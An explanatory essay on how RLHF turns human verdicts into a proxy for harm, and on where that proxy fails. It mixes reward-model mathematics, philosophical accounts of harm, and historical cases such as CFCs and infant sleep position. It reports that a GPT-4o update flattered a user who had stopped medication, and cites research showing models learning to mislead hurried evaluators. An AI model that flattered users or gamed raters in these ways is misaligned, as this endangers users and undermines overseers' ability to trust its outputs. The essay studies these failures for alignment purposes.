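# Harmful and judged harmful: where human verdicts fail as a stand-in for harm

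## How AI systems are taught what is harmful from human verdicts

An answer from an AI system is harmful if it makes someone worse off, whether or not anyone notices. It is judged harmful if a particular evaluator calls it harmful, given the information they have at the time. The two usually coincide. Developers of chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude want their systems to do no harm, but they can rarely observe harm, which mostly happens later and somewhere else. Instead, they collect verdicts from people who have read the system's outputs. A verdict can be a label, a score, or a choice between two outputs. The developers then train the system to produce outputs that get good verdicts. The verdicts serve as a proxy for harm, which means they are a measurable quantity used in place of the one the developers care about.

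In late April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days. Gerken reported in *Update that made ChatGPT 'dangerously' sycophantic pulled* (BBC News) that a Reddit user had told ChatGPT about deciding to stop taking medication and had received the reply "I am so proud of you, and I honour your journey." OpenAI declined to comment on the exchange, which is known only from the user's account. The update as a whole had nevertheless earned good ratings. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to its training signals, and the small group of users who tried the update before launch seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI weighed their doubts against the good ratings, decided to launch, and later called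 this the wrong decision.

In an invented example, a person with epilepsy writes that they have gone a year without a seizure and asks about stopping their tablets. Reply A congratulates them and tells them to trust their body. Reply B warns that stopping suddenly can bring the seizures back and tells them to see their doctor first. Reply A is dangerous, but it is also more pleasant to read.

### From verdicts to a trained model

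The standard way to shape a model's behaviour with human verdicts is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It starts with a language model already trained on a large body of text and usually also on some examples of good answers.

Raters, who are paid workers or ordinary users whose verdicts are used to train or test a model, then compare outputs. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), from the AI company Anthropic, paid workers chatted with models of 52 billion parameters and picked one of two possible replies at each turn. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI had raters rank four to nine outputs for each prompt, and a ranking of nine yields up to 36 pairs (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022).

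Training produces hundreds of thousands of outputs, too many to show to people one by one. So the developers next fit a reward model, a second model that reads a prompt and an output and returns a single number, r, as a prediction of how raters would receive it. The usual link between these numbers and the raters' choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, which statisticians devised in the 1950s for ranking things from paired comparisons:

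P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b)))

Fitting adjusts the reward model to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. Suppose 75 of 100 raters prefer reply A, the reassuring one. The formula returns 0.75 when A's score exceeds B's by ln(0.75/0.25) = ln 3 ≈ 1.10. A well-fitted reward model might therefore score A at 1.10 and B at 0, or equally A at 6.10 and B at 5, since the formula uses only the difference.

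The difference between two scores reflects how reliably people prefer one output to another, not how much is at stake. If 95 of 100 raters prefer a polite reply to a rude one, the formula sets their scores ln 19, or about 2.94, apart. That is more than twice the distance between the replies about epilepsy tablets. Bai and colleagues let workers mark how strongly they felt, but used the marks only to discard the weakest preferences and counted the rest equally.

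The last step trains the policy, which is the name for the language model itself when one thinks of it as a rule for choosing outputs. The policy writes an output, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring outputs become likelier and low-scoring ones rarer. Developers often subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, so that the quantity to maximise is

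average r(output) − β × KL(policy, starting model)

Here KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, and β sets how strongly the rule penalizes that movement. The best possible policy under this rule multiplies each output's starting probability by e^(r/β), then rescales the results so that they add up to one. If the starting model produces A and B equally often and β is 0.5, the odds of A over B become e^(1.10/0.5), or 9 to 1. The model then gives the reassuring reply nine times in ten, although three raters in four preferred it. OpenAI set β to 0.02 for InstructGPT. At that value the same calculation makes A almost certain, although in practice training stops long before the policy reaches this limit.

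Optimisation therefore magnifies whatever the verdicts contain, including their mistakes. A measure that tracks something well tends to stop tracking it once it becomes the target, a pattern known as Goodhart's law after the economist Charles Goodhart. Approval is a fair guide to quality among outputs that weren't selected for it. After training, the policy mostly produces outputs that raters approve of, including those they approve of by mistake.

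### What developers want, what raters report, what the reward model predicts

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, give separate names to three quantities that the word "reward" tends to blur together. Applied to the epilepsy case, they look like this:

| Quantity | What it stands for | Replies A and B |
|---|---|---|
| R* | What the developer truly wants, here an answer that leaves the user no worse off | B is better |
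| R-human | What raters report, typically individuals short of time | 75 of 100 prefer A |
| R-train | What the reward model predicts that raters will report | A scores 1.10 higher, which predicts 75 of 100 |

The difference between harmful and judged harmful is the gap between R* and R-human. Because the reward model in the table predicts the raters' verdicts exactly, it steers the policy toward the dangerous reply. A larger reward model, or more verdicts from the same people, would only reproduce their mistake more accurately. In experiments by Wen and colleagues, where people had a few minutes to judge each answer, RLHF raised approval more than it raised correctness.

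R* is rarely available. Wen and colleagues note that experts working without a time limit typically establish it, sometimes several of them together, which is too expensive for large-scale training. A good set of tests can establish it for a computer program, but no such tests exist for advice about tablets.

A reward model can also mispredict its raters, which is a different fault with different remedies. Bai and colleagues looked for it by splitting their comparisons in half and fitting a separate reward model to each half. They trained policies against one model and used the other as an independent check. The two models' scores stayed close up to about 150,000 training samples. Beyond that point, the model used in training gave higher scores on average, a sign that the policy had begun to exploit that model's quirks. The test is a good way to detect this overfitting, but it cannot detect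 an error that the raters share. Both halves of the data came from the same pool of workers, so if most of them like reassuring advice, both reward models will give it high scores and the two scores will rise together.

The same distinction matters when reading theoretical work on "imperfect rewards". In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) proved for a simplified class of policies that some errors in a proxy do no damage and that others even speed up learning. For instance, if a mediocre output scores too low, the policy will not get stuck on it. This is a useful corrective to counting every scoring error as equally bad. For RLHF, however, their ground truth is a reward function that they assume governs human preferences, so their results concern the distance between R-train and R-human and do not address the distance between R-human and R*.

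It can be hard to tell from a single case whether a reward model mispredicted the raters or the raters' verdict was wrong. One of Bai and colleagues' test items is a question about how the US presidential election works, with two possible answers. One is an admission of ignorance with a suggestion to search the web, and the other is a fluent explanation with wrong figures for the number of electors. Their reward models scored the fluent answer much higher. The researchers suspected that the models had mispredicted the raters because the item, which people had written, was too unlike the machine-written text in the training data. But a worker who did not look up the figures might also have chosen the fluent answer, in which case the models predicted the verdict correctly and the verdict was wrong. More varied training data would fix a misprediction, but it would not correct the rater's mistake.

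### What developers told their raters

How closely verdicts follow harm depends partly on the question that raters answer. Bai and colleagues chose not to define their terms and let workers "interpret these concepts as they see fit", hoping that varied data and the wisdom of the crowd would make up for lighter checking. To collect the data on harm, workers tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour, a practice called red-teaming, and at each turn picked the more harmful of two replies. The core dataset held 42,000 of these comparisons. The instructions told workers to get the assistant to say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful" things, and the researchers' examples were toxic language and help with a bank robbery.

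Harm of that sort is visible in the text itself, unlike calm but mistaken medical advice, which workers had little help in catching. The researchers later suggested treating confident inaccuracy on important questions as harmful, but they sent that message only to a select group of about 30 workers, not to the wider pool whose main task was red-teaming. On the separate task of choosing the more helpful reply, the researchers told workers to reward only honest answers. They did not expect much fact-checking, and workers often preferred replies with web links that led nowhere. The researchers agreed with the workers on only about 63 percent of comparisons.

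OpenAI's instructions for InstructGPT came much closer to describing actual harm. They said a harmless output should not cause physical, psychological or social harm to people, or damage property, the environment or the institutions on which human wellbeing depends. Bad real-world advice counted as a failure. But raters still judged these effects only by reading text, and in borderline cases their guiding question was which output they would rather receive from a customer assistant. These instructions also applied only to the final tests. When labelling the training data, raters put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. OpenAI had also chosen its raters partly for how well they agreed with its researchers in flagging "sensitive" text, meaning text that could arouse strong negative feelings. This favoured people who were good at noticing offence, which is only one kind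 of harm and rarely a hidden one.

### Written rules and AI judges

Since 2022 developers have moved much of this work from raters' intuitions to written rules, and from human judges to AI ones. Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) used an AI model, following written principles, in place of human raters to compare responses for harm, although the model under training had already learned helpfulness from human verdicts. In 2024 OpenAI published the first version of its Model Spec, a long document on how its models should behave. *Introducing the Model Spec* presented it as guidance for the researchers and trainers who carry out RLHF.

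By 2026 an AI judge was applying the Model Spec directly, at least for testing. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes a set of 596 prompts, each with a short rubric stating what compliance means in that situation. The judge, OpenAI's GPT-5 Thinking, reads the Model Spec, the conversation and the rubric, then scores the response from 1 to 7. It scores each response five times, and a median of 6 or 7 counts as compliance. GPT-4o complied on 72 percent of prompts, and GPT-5 Thinking, which graded its own responses, complied on 89 percent.

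Human verdicts still enter at several points. People decide what the rules are: dozens of OpenAI's staff have written parts of the Model Spec, and OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the meaning of "helpful and safe" as a product of value-laden decisions that intelligence alone cannot settle. People also check the AI judge. Guo and Wolfe tested each rubric on sample responses that humans had labelled as compliant or not. Where the results differed from the labels, a further manual review determined whether the rubric, the AI judge or the human label was at fault. Allowing for errors in the label is an improvement because a careful second reading can overrule a hasty first one, but the second reading is also a human verdict.

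AI judges sometimes receive instructions close to those given to human raters. The prompt for judging harm in *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) includes an instruction to consider the response carefully and "use your overall judgement", nearly the words that Bai and colleagues gave their workers for the helpfulness task. It also includes a question about whether the response gives consequential advice "without modesty or care", so wrong advice in a modest tone might well pass. Paid raters also remain in use. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic describes training toward the values in a written constitution, as well as workers who help improve its models through "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing".

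Written rules can narrow the gap between what is harmful and what people judge harmful. A rule against encouraging people to stop taking a prescribed drug lets the judge apply a doctor's knowledge to every conversation, including those where a lone rater would have seen nothing wrong. Other training signals don't depend on opinion, such as when a program checks mathematics. But a rule covers only the harms its writers foresaw, and nobody has a program that checks whether advice left a person worse off.

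Where training still relies on human verdicts, those verdicts can fail to match the actual harm for several reasons. The damage may be too small, too scattered or too late for a rater to see. The system may deceive its evaluators about the facts, or change the standards by which people judge. Raters may also reward agreement, or the task may be beyond their expertise.

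## What "harmful" means when nobody is asked

Suppose the person with epilepsy takes the advice in reply A, stops the tablets, and has a seizure in the bath three weeks later. They blame bad luck, and the rater who preferred reply A never hears about the seizure. Reply A still harmed them. Philosophers disagree about what makes this true, and their main disagreement is over what to compare the person's condition with.

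On the counterfactual comparative account, the most widely held, an act harms someone if they would have been better off without it. Joel Feinberg defended an influential version in the 1980s, and Derek Parfit gave another in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). On the temporal account, people suffer harm when they are worse off than they were before. On non-comparative accounts, they suffer harm when they are badly off, however well off they were before or would otherwise have been. Elizabeth Harman, for instance, holds that an act harms people if it causes them pain, discomfort, disease, deformity, disability or death.

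All three accounts count the seizure as a harm. The person would have kept taking the tablets if they had read reply B, they had been free of seizures for a year, and a seizure in the bath is bad for anyone.

### Where the accounts come apart

Other cases divide them. *A Hybrid Account of Harm* (Unruh 2022) discusses three. Al breaks Tim's nose, but someone else would have broken it if Al hadn't. Batman means to give Robin a set of golf clubs, but tries them out and keeps them. A professor with a very high IQ takes a drug that lowers it by a few points. *A Simple Analysis of Harm* (Johansson and Risberg) describes a fourth. A boy is recovering from a long illness when his mother gives him a drug that makes some of his symptoms chronic, so he stays as ill as he was.

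| Case | Common intuition | Worse off than otherwise | Worse off than before | Badly off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tim's broken nose | Harm | No harm | Harm | Harm |
| Robin's missing golf clubs | No harm | Harm | No harm | No harm |
| The professor's lost IQ points | Harm | Harm | Harm | No harm |
| The boy's halted recovery | Harm | Harm | No harm | Harm |

Each account gives at least one answer that most people find wrong, and its defenders have replies.

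The broken nose is a case of preemption, in which one cause produces an effect that another would otherwise have produced. Tim would have been no better off without Al's punch, so on the counterfactual account the punch did him no harm. Thieme, in *The question-centered account of harm and benefit*, attributes this problem to measuring every act by the same criterion, and proposes giving priority to the alternatives relevant to the choice at hand. Unruh instead separates the question of whether Al harmed Tim from whether Tim is in a harmed state. She thinks the counterfactual comparison seemed plausible only because it helps answer the first question. The second doesn't depend on that comparison, since Tim's nose is broken whatever else might have happened.

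The golf clubs case raises the problem of telling harm from a mere failure to benefit. Hanna (2015), in *Harm*, defends the counterfactual account by accepting its implication that Batman harmed Robin when he changed his mind. Others keep the comparison but change the baseline, so that Robin is harmed only if he could expect the clubs.

Unruh defends the temporal account in cases like the sick boy's by pointing out that he is still worse off than before he fell ill, and that the drug makes this harm more severe by prolonging it. She finds no such answer for someone born with a painful condition, who has never been better off. The counterfactual account is also hard to apply to some of these births. Gardner (2014) compares Alex, whose poor health someone induced, with Billy, whose mother selected an embryo for equally poor health. Alex would otherwise have been healthier. But Billy would not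 have existed without the selection, so it is hard to say that the selection left him worse off. Parfit named this the non-identity problem.

Non-comparative accounts handle Billy's case easily but don't count the professor as harmed, because the professor is still very clever. Seana Shiffrin, who defends such an account, accepts this kind of result and denies that a billionaire is harmed by losing a thousand dollars. Rabenberg (2015), in *Harm*, finds that strange and adds the case of a genius whom a brain injury leaves with average intelligence. Unruh combines two of the accounts, proposing that people suffer harm if their life contains something bad for them or if their well-being is lower than it was.

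Some philosophers have tried to avoid the choice. In "The Metaphysics of Harm" (2008), Matthew Hanser treats suffering harm as an event in which someone loses a basic good, such as health, or is prevented from gaining one. This covers both the professor and the boy. Ben Bradley, in "Doing Away with Harm" (2012), called the notion of harm a "Frankensteinian jumble" and recommended replacing it with better-behaved ones. Johansson and Risberg defend the starting point, that to harm someone is to adversely affect their well-being. They argue that people understand "adversely affect" well enough to apply it without a further definition, but concede that this may be less illuminating than the accounts it replaces.

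None of these accounts refers to a verdict. They differ over the role of the past, the alternatives and the idea of a bad state, but on all of them, whether someone is harmed depends on how things go for that person. Shiffrin's comes closest to an exception, since she defines harm as a condition sharply at odds with a person's will, but she means the will of the person in that condition, not an observer's opinion of the case. Rabenberg imagines breaking an unconscious person's arm and then restoring it to its original state. He counts the break as a harm even if nobody ever notices it.

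### Harm in numbers

Two groups of researchers have turned these ideas into definitions precise enough to compute. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, start from the counterfactual account and compare what an agent did with a default action, such as giving no treatment. They assume a causal model, a set of equations that describes how actions and background conditions produce outcomes. If the agent took action a and outcome y followed, then, leaving out background conditions,

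harm(a, y) = sum over y* of P(y* under the default, given a and y) × max(0, U(y*) − U(y))

Here y* is an outcome that the default action might have produced, and U measures how good an outcome is for the person affected. The formula counts only the outcomes that would have been better than what actually happened, and weights each improvement by its probability.

Their example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 percent of patients and does nothing for the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80 percent and kills the other 20 percent. Let survival count as 1 and death as 0, and assume that a patient's response to treatment is unrelated to whether they would have survived without it. For every 100 patients, the results are:

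| | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Survive | 80 | 80 |
| Survive, but would have died untreated | 30 | 40 |
| Die, but would have lived untreated | 0 | 10 |
| Net gain over no treatment | 30 | 30 |

Treatment 1 doesn't help 40 patients, and 20 of them die of the disease. Treatment 2 kills 20 patients, half of whom would have lived without it. The formula assigns each of these 20 deaths a harm of 0.5 × (1 − 0) = 0.5. Since a fifth of patients die, the expected harm per patient is 0.1, compared with 0 for treatment 1. Richens and colleagues suggest subtracting λ times the harm from the ordinary utility, where λ measures aversion to causing harm. With λ = 1, treatment 1 scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores 0.7.

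The two treatments have the same survival figures, so telling them apart requires knowing why the patients died, and therefore what would have happened otherwise. Richens and colleagues build a general theorem on this. It covers any objective that depends only on the circumstances, the action and the outcome, including one learned from human feedback. For every such objective, there is some change in how actions lead to outcomes after which the best-scoring policy is needlessly harmful, meaning that another policy would serve the person at least as well on average with less harm. Retraining under the new conditions doesn't help. The theorem assumes that the person's welfare depends on outcomes, not only on the agent's action. It doesn't show that such changes in how actions lead to outcomes are common.

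Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use a default level of welfare in place of a default action. On their definition, an act harms someone if two conditions hold:

1. The outcome is worse for them than the default.
2. The act, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

Their test for causation solves the problem of preemption by letting some of the actual facts stay fixed while the act changes. Nobody else actually hit Tim. If that stays fixed and Al does not punch him, Tim's nose remains intact, so Al's punch caused the break. In the golf clubs case, if Robin had no reason to expect the clubs, his welfare without them equals the default, so the first condition fails.

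They also work through a case in which a self-driving car is on course to hit a stationary vehicle within 8 seconds. Its design allows a driver 10 seconds to take over, so it steers into the safety fence without alerting Bob, the driver. Bob's welfare is 1 if he is unhurt, 0.5 if the car hits the fence and 0 if it hits the vehicle, and the default is 1. His actual welfare of 0.5 is below the default. If one holds fixed that the car did not hit the vehicle, Bob would have been unhurt without the swerve, so the swerve harmed him. But it did not *strictly* harm him, because doing nothing would have led to the collision and a welfare of 0. Bob disagrees, saying that with an alert he would have steered around the vehicle and had a welfare of 1. If he is right, the car did strictly harm him.

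Beckers and colleagues criticise the measure of Richens and colleagues with the example of a doctor who prescribes a suitable drug to which the patient has a rare and terrible allergic reaction. If the default action is to follow clinical guidelines, the doctor took it, so the measure gives a harm of zero. Richens and colleagues reply that some harmless acts count as harmful under the rival definition, and that it is impossible to compute for all but simple models. Neither group offers a general method for choosing its default, which is an action for Richens and colleagues and a level of welfare for Beckers and colleagues.

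### The case of chlorofluorocarbons

If harm depends on how things go for people, everyone can be wrong about it at once. This happened with chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), compounds of chlorine, fluorine and carbon that manufacturers introduced as refrigerants around 1930. They replaced substances such as ammonia, chloromethane and sulfur dioxide. Centro Mario Molina's *Research on chlorofluorocarbons designated a chemical landmark* explains that people welcomed CFCs because they were chemically inert, whereas the older refrigerants were toxic or flammable. CFCs later also became the propellant in spray cans.

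In the early 1970s the British scientist James Lovelock measured CFCs in the air far out at sea and found them everywhere. He published his results in *Nature* in 1973 and wrote that the compounds posed "no conceivable hazard". According to Lawrence Hall of Science's *A Mystery Solved*, he later found this to be completely wrong.

The correction began in June 1974, also in *Nature*. Molina and Rowland, in *Stratospheric sink for chlorofluoromethanes*, argued that the compounds' inertness was the source of the danger. Because almost nothing near the ground breaks them down, they could last 40 to 150 years and drift up into the stratosphere, where sunlight splits them and frees chlorine atoms. A chlorine atom then destroys ozone in a cycle:

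Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out of the cycle unchanged and can begin again. Stratospheric ozone absorbs ultraviolet light, so its loss exposes people to more of the radiation that causes skin cancer. Molina and Rowland expected CFC concentrations to reach 10 to 30 times their level at the time. Researchers reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and governments agreed to limit CFCs in the Montreal Protocol of 1987. Molina and Rowland shared the 1995 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

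### The argument from past error

The history supports an argument with three premises:

1. Sincere and competent people called CFCs harmless.
2. They were mistaken.
3. The word "harmless" did not change its meaning when they found out.

It follows that their verdict did not fix the extension of "harmful", which is the set of cases to which the concept applies.

The weak point of the first premise is sincerity. According to *The Discovery of Global Warming*, Lovelock made his remark because he did not wish "to stir up environmentalists". This makes him an imperfect witness, but others also believed that CFCs were harmless. Environment & Society Portal's *Hypothesis that CFCs damage ozone layer* describes this as the accepted view until Molina and Rowland challenged it. Lovelock was also competent, since he knew more than almost anyone about where the compounds were.

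CFCs were already breaking up in the stratosphere in 1973, though nobody had evidence against them and Lovelock may have been reasonable to write what he did. Anyone who rejects the second premise because CFCs were harmless by the standards of 1973 is confusing a reasonable verdict with a true one. If verdicts made things harmful, Molina and Rowland's paper would have turned CFCs from harmless to harmful, and the simplest way to protect the public would have been not to publish it.

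The third premise excludes the possibility that people simply began to use the word differently, as happened with "planet" in 2006, when astronomers changed the definition and removed Pluto from the list. People who had called Pluto a planet in 1990 had made no error. The dispute over CFCs, by contrast, was about facts. Physics Today's *Fluorocarbons and the stratosphere* reports that chemists, physicists and atmospheric scientists were working on the question "Are the fluorocarbons depleting the ozone, and if so, how badly?" Manufacturers defended their products and called for more research, which would not have helped if the two sides had merely been using a word in different senses.

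The conclusion is only that actual verdicts, based on the information available in 1973, did not settle what was harmful. Harm could still be a response-dependent concept, meaning that whether it applies depends on how suitable people would respond in suitable conditions, such as with full information.

### Water and arthritis

The argument assumes that people can use a word competently and still be wrong about much of what it applies to. Two thought experiments in the philosophy of language explain how that is possible.

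In "The Meaning of 'Meaning'" (1975), Hilary Putnam imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like Earth except that the liquid in its lakes and taps has a different chemical composition, which he called XYZ. The liquid looks and tastes like water, and the inhabitants call it "water". In 1750 nobody on either planet knew enough chemistry to tell the two liquids apart. Putnam argued that the word already applied to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth. Speakers on Earth had attached "water" to the liquid around them and to anything else that was the same liquid, and composition determined what was the same. A traveller from Earth who called a glass of XYZ "water" would have been wrong, even if every expert alive in 1750 had agreed.

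Tyler Burge's "Individualism and the Mental" (1979) describes a man who has had arthritis for years and knows a good deal about it. He comes to believe it has spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him it can't have, because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints, and he accepts the correction. Burge then imagines the same man, with the same bodily history and inner life, in a community where "arthritis" also covers ailments of the thigh. There his belief would have been true, but it would not have been about arthritis. What a person means by a word therefore depends partly on how the people around them use it.

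Burge's case fits a rater who calls a harmful reply harmless, then defers to a doctor who explains the danger. It does not fit the CFC case, because in 1973 there was no better-informed community to defer to. Putnam's case does allow a whole community to be wrong, but samples of water share a hidden composition, whereas a seizure, a theft and a sunburn do not. Johansson and Risberg note that an analysis of the ordinary concept of water would not reveal that water is H₂O, but they are inclined to think that an analysis of harm as an adverse effect on well-being does reveal what harm is.

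The argument from past error does not depend on harm having a hidden composition. "Poisonous" applies to whatever sickens or kills those who swallow it, and people can understand the word while being wrong about a particular mushroom. Similarly, "harmful" applies to whatever makes people worse off, and whether something does that depends on facts about the world.

### Facts, values and baselines

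The strongest objection is that these accounts still depend on human evaluation, only in a different place. None of them mentions a verdict, but all rely on some notion of being well or badly off, which most of their defenders deliberately leave open. The formal versions also need a default. Someone has to supply both, and it is hard to see how they could without judging what matters.

Beckers and colleagues give the example of a diner who leaves no tip. In the United States, where waiters depend on tips, the natural default is that the waiter receives one, so the diner harmed him. In a European country where nobody expects a tip, the diner did not. The causes and the sums of money can be identical in both cases. Beckers and colleagues also treat disagreement about whether a doctor harms a patient in great pain by ending the patient's life as disagreement about the right default. They say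 that reasonable people can disagree about which default to choose, and they regard this flexibility as an advantage of their definition. Alastair Norcross goes further and argues that whether an act counts as a harm depends on which alternative the context supplies. *Some Acts Really Harm* defends the standard account against him and argues that this account can classify some acts as harmful without reference to a context.

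Whether CFCs were harmful also depends on what they are compared with. A family with a new refrigerator in 1950 may well have been better off than if refrigerators had still used toxic refrigerants. But if an equally safe refrigerant without chlorine had been found, people would have had the same benefit without a thinner ozone layer. Which comparison matters depends on whether one is judging the decision to introduce CFCs in 1930 or the decision to keep using them after 1974.

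The objection is correct that facts alone do not determine what is harmful. But it does not justify the 1973 verdict that CFCs posed no hazard. Lovelock reached that verdict because he did not know about the chlorine, not because he had an unusual view of welfare or an unusual baseline. He did not think spray cans were worth losing the ozone layer. Once people agreed on the chemistry, the verdict was hard to defend.

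This suggests that we can tell an error about facts from a dispute about values by asking whether the disagreement would continue if both sides knew what had happened and what would have happened otherwise. The dispute over the tip would continue. Bob's quarrel with the carmaker might end, since much of it concerns whether he could have steered around a stationary vehicle in under 8 seconds. The argument from past error covers only mistakes that more knowledge would correct, so it does not show that a whole society could be wrong about what makes a life go well.

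Many verdicts on AI outputs involve both kinds of question. In Richens and colleagues' formula, U stands for the preferences of the person affected, which a rater can't access directly. Some people with epilepsy would accept a higher risk of seizures to be rid of their tablets' side effects. A rater comparing replies A and B has to guess how much stopping the tablets would raise that risk and how much the side effects matter to this user. A neurologist could correct the first guess, but the rater would still need to ask the user about the second.

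## What "judged harmful" means, and whose judgement counts

Whether reply A harms the person with epilepsy depends on what happens to that person, but people's judgements of the reply can vary. A worker with a minute to choose between two replies may see nothing wrong with it. A neurologist would probably object, and so might the same worker after hearing about the seizure. "Judged harmful" can therefore mean several things, and to mean one of them a speaker has to specify who judges, with what information, and when.

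### One piece of advice, five judges

We can rank the settings from a single hurried rater up to a judge who knows everything relevant and has thought it through. A real case shows how far up this ranking a mistaken verdict can persist.

Between 1943 and 1988, books recommended putting babies to sleep on their front. According to *Infant sleeping position and the sudden infant death syndrome* (2005), a review of both the medical studies and the books, this advice came from an untested theory. By 1970, the available studies combined put the odds of sudden infant death 2.93 times as high for babies who slept on their front as for those who slept on their back. Because such deaths are rare, that means roughly three times the risk. The estimate was imprecise (95 percent confidence interval 1.15 to 7.47), but even the low end meant higher odds for babies who slept on their front.

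Imagine that a chatbot had existed in 1975 and had given a parent the standard advice. The verdicts would probably have been these:

| Judge | What the judge goes on | Verdict in 1975 |
|---|---|---|
| One hurried rater | The reply sounds sensible | Harmless |
| A majority of raters | The same impression, many times over | Harmless |
| Experts | The accepted theory | Harmless |
| A rater told every relevant fact | About three times the risk of death | Harmful |
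| A rater after ideal reflection | The same facts, fully weighed | Harmful |

The experts and the fully informed rater reach opposite verdicts. More raters, or better qualified ones, would only have made developers more confident in the wrong answer. Reflection changes nothing in this case because everyone already agrees that a baby's death is bad. Reflection could matter more to someone weighing the side effects of epilepsy tablets against the risk of seizures. The verdict also depends on the date, since the advice changed around the early 1990s and a few years later even a hurried rater might have called the chatbot's reply harmful.

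The review estimates that pooling the evidence in 1970 might have prevented more than 10,000 infant deaths in the UK, and at least 50,000 across Europe, the United States and Australasia. It also found that the effect of the advice was partly hidden, probably because low-risk families were more likely to follow it. As front sleeping spread, the babies who slept that way looked healthier, and the difference in deaths between them and other babies shrank.

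In 1975 the decisive facts were in print but nobody had combined them, whereas with peanuts the facts were not yet known. Early guidelines recommended keeping peanut from children until the age of three, which *Early introduction of foods to prevent food allergy* attributes to expert opinion alone. Doubts grew when researchers found a tenfold difference in peanut allergy between Jewish children in the UK and in Israel, who had similar genes but ate different foods as infants. *Early Peanut Introduction for Allergy Prevention* says this finding inspired a trial called LEAP, whose results appeared in 2015. Researchers randomly assigned 640 infants at high risk of the allergy either to eat peanut regularly or to avoid it until they were five. *Prevention of Food Allergy* reports that 3.2 percent of the children in the peanut group developed the allergy, compared with 17.2 percent in the avoidance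 group.

Here the experts made the opposite mistake. They would have objected to a chatbot that suggested feeding peanut early to such a baby, although avoiding peanut was riskier for most of these babies. (The trial excluded infants whose skin tests suggested they were already allergic.) A rater "told every relevant fact" may therefore need facts that nobody has yet discovered.

### How far raters disagree

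Real raters often contradict one another. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, used 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe answer. They recruited 123 raters in the United States, spread across age and ethnic groups, and discarded the work of 19 for poor quality. The remaining 104 each rated all 350 conversations, answering 16 questions about each one and taking a median of 120 seconds per conversation. A single "yes" made a rater's verdict on a conversation "unsafe". Just over 60 percent of the verdicts were safe, 33 percent unsafe and 6 percent unsure.

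An in-house safety expert also labelled every conversation, and five more experts checked the label. The expert label differed from the crowd's majority label on 34 percent of conversations. In 30 percent of conversations only the expert label was "unsafe", and in 4 percent only the majority label was. The experts may have noticed dangers that the crowd missed. But they wrote the guidelines for raters, and the questions covered policy breaches such as promoting a brand, so some of the difference may reflect knowledge of the rules rather than of harm.

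Taking a majority vote can change a verdict as well as make it more consistent. If one rater in three would call a conversation unsafe, a single rater drawn at random will do so 33 percent of the time, a panel of five voting by majority 21 percent of the time, and a panel of 104 almost never. Enlarging the panel helps if most raters are right, but if the minority has spotted a real danger, it makes the correct verdict less likely.

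In *Whose View of Safety?*, a later study by some of the same researchers, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) asked 637 people from 30 combinations of gender, age and ethnicity to judge AI-generated images together with their prompts. Agreement across the 1,000 image-prompt pairs was 0.24, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers deliberately favoured images that had divided earlier raters, so agreement on ordinary outputs would probably be higher.

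They also asked raters how harmful they found each image and how harmful others would find it. Raters gave lower scores on average when answering for themselves. Differences between groups were modest and depended on the question. In a random pairing, the probability that a Black rater gave a higher score than a White rater was 0.57 when both answered for themselves and 0.53 when both predicted what others would think, where 0.5 would be an even chance. Expert raters were not consistently stricter than ordinary ones. Raters trained in safety policy missed many images that this more varied crowd flagged for bias, whereas in the DICES data, mostly the experts flagged what the crowd had passed.

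In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people score the same 150 requests to an AI system for harmfulness from 0 to 100. People disagreed most about requests in the middle-to-high range. Features of the request, such as a link to crime or to harming children, explained 27 percent of the variation in scores. The raters' demographic and psychological traits explained 2 percent, or 7 percent when the researchers allowed the traits to interact. So a developer who knew a rater's age, politics and values would still predict that rater's scores badly. Immediate physical dangers raised scores, while links to psychological or social harm went with lower ones.

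If each case has one right answer, these disagreements set a minimum for the number of mistakes. When 60 raters call a conversation safe and 40 call it unsafe, at least 40 are wrong. They don't set a maximum, because all 100 raters could agree on a case and still be wrong, as they might have been about front sleeping.

### Experts, and what they know about the user

Experts do not always agree. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) gave three psychiatrists 360 chatbot responses to invented messages about mental health. After a 90-minute session to align their standards, the psychiatrists scored each response on eight scales. Depending on the scale, 9% to 30% of the variation in scores came from differences between the responses, and the rest came from differences between the psychiatrists or chance. The conventional minimum for the share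 from the responses is 40%. That share was 19% for the severity of potential harm and 16% for its likelihood. The psychiatrists disagreed more about responses to suicidal thoughts than about responses concerning attention disorders.

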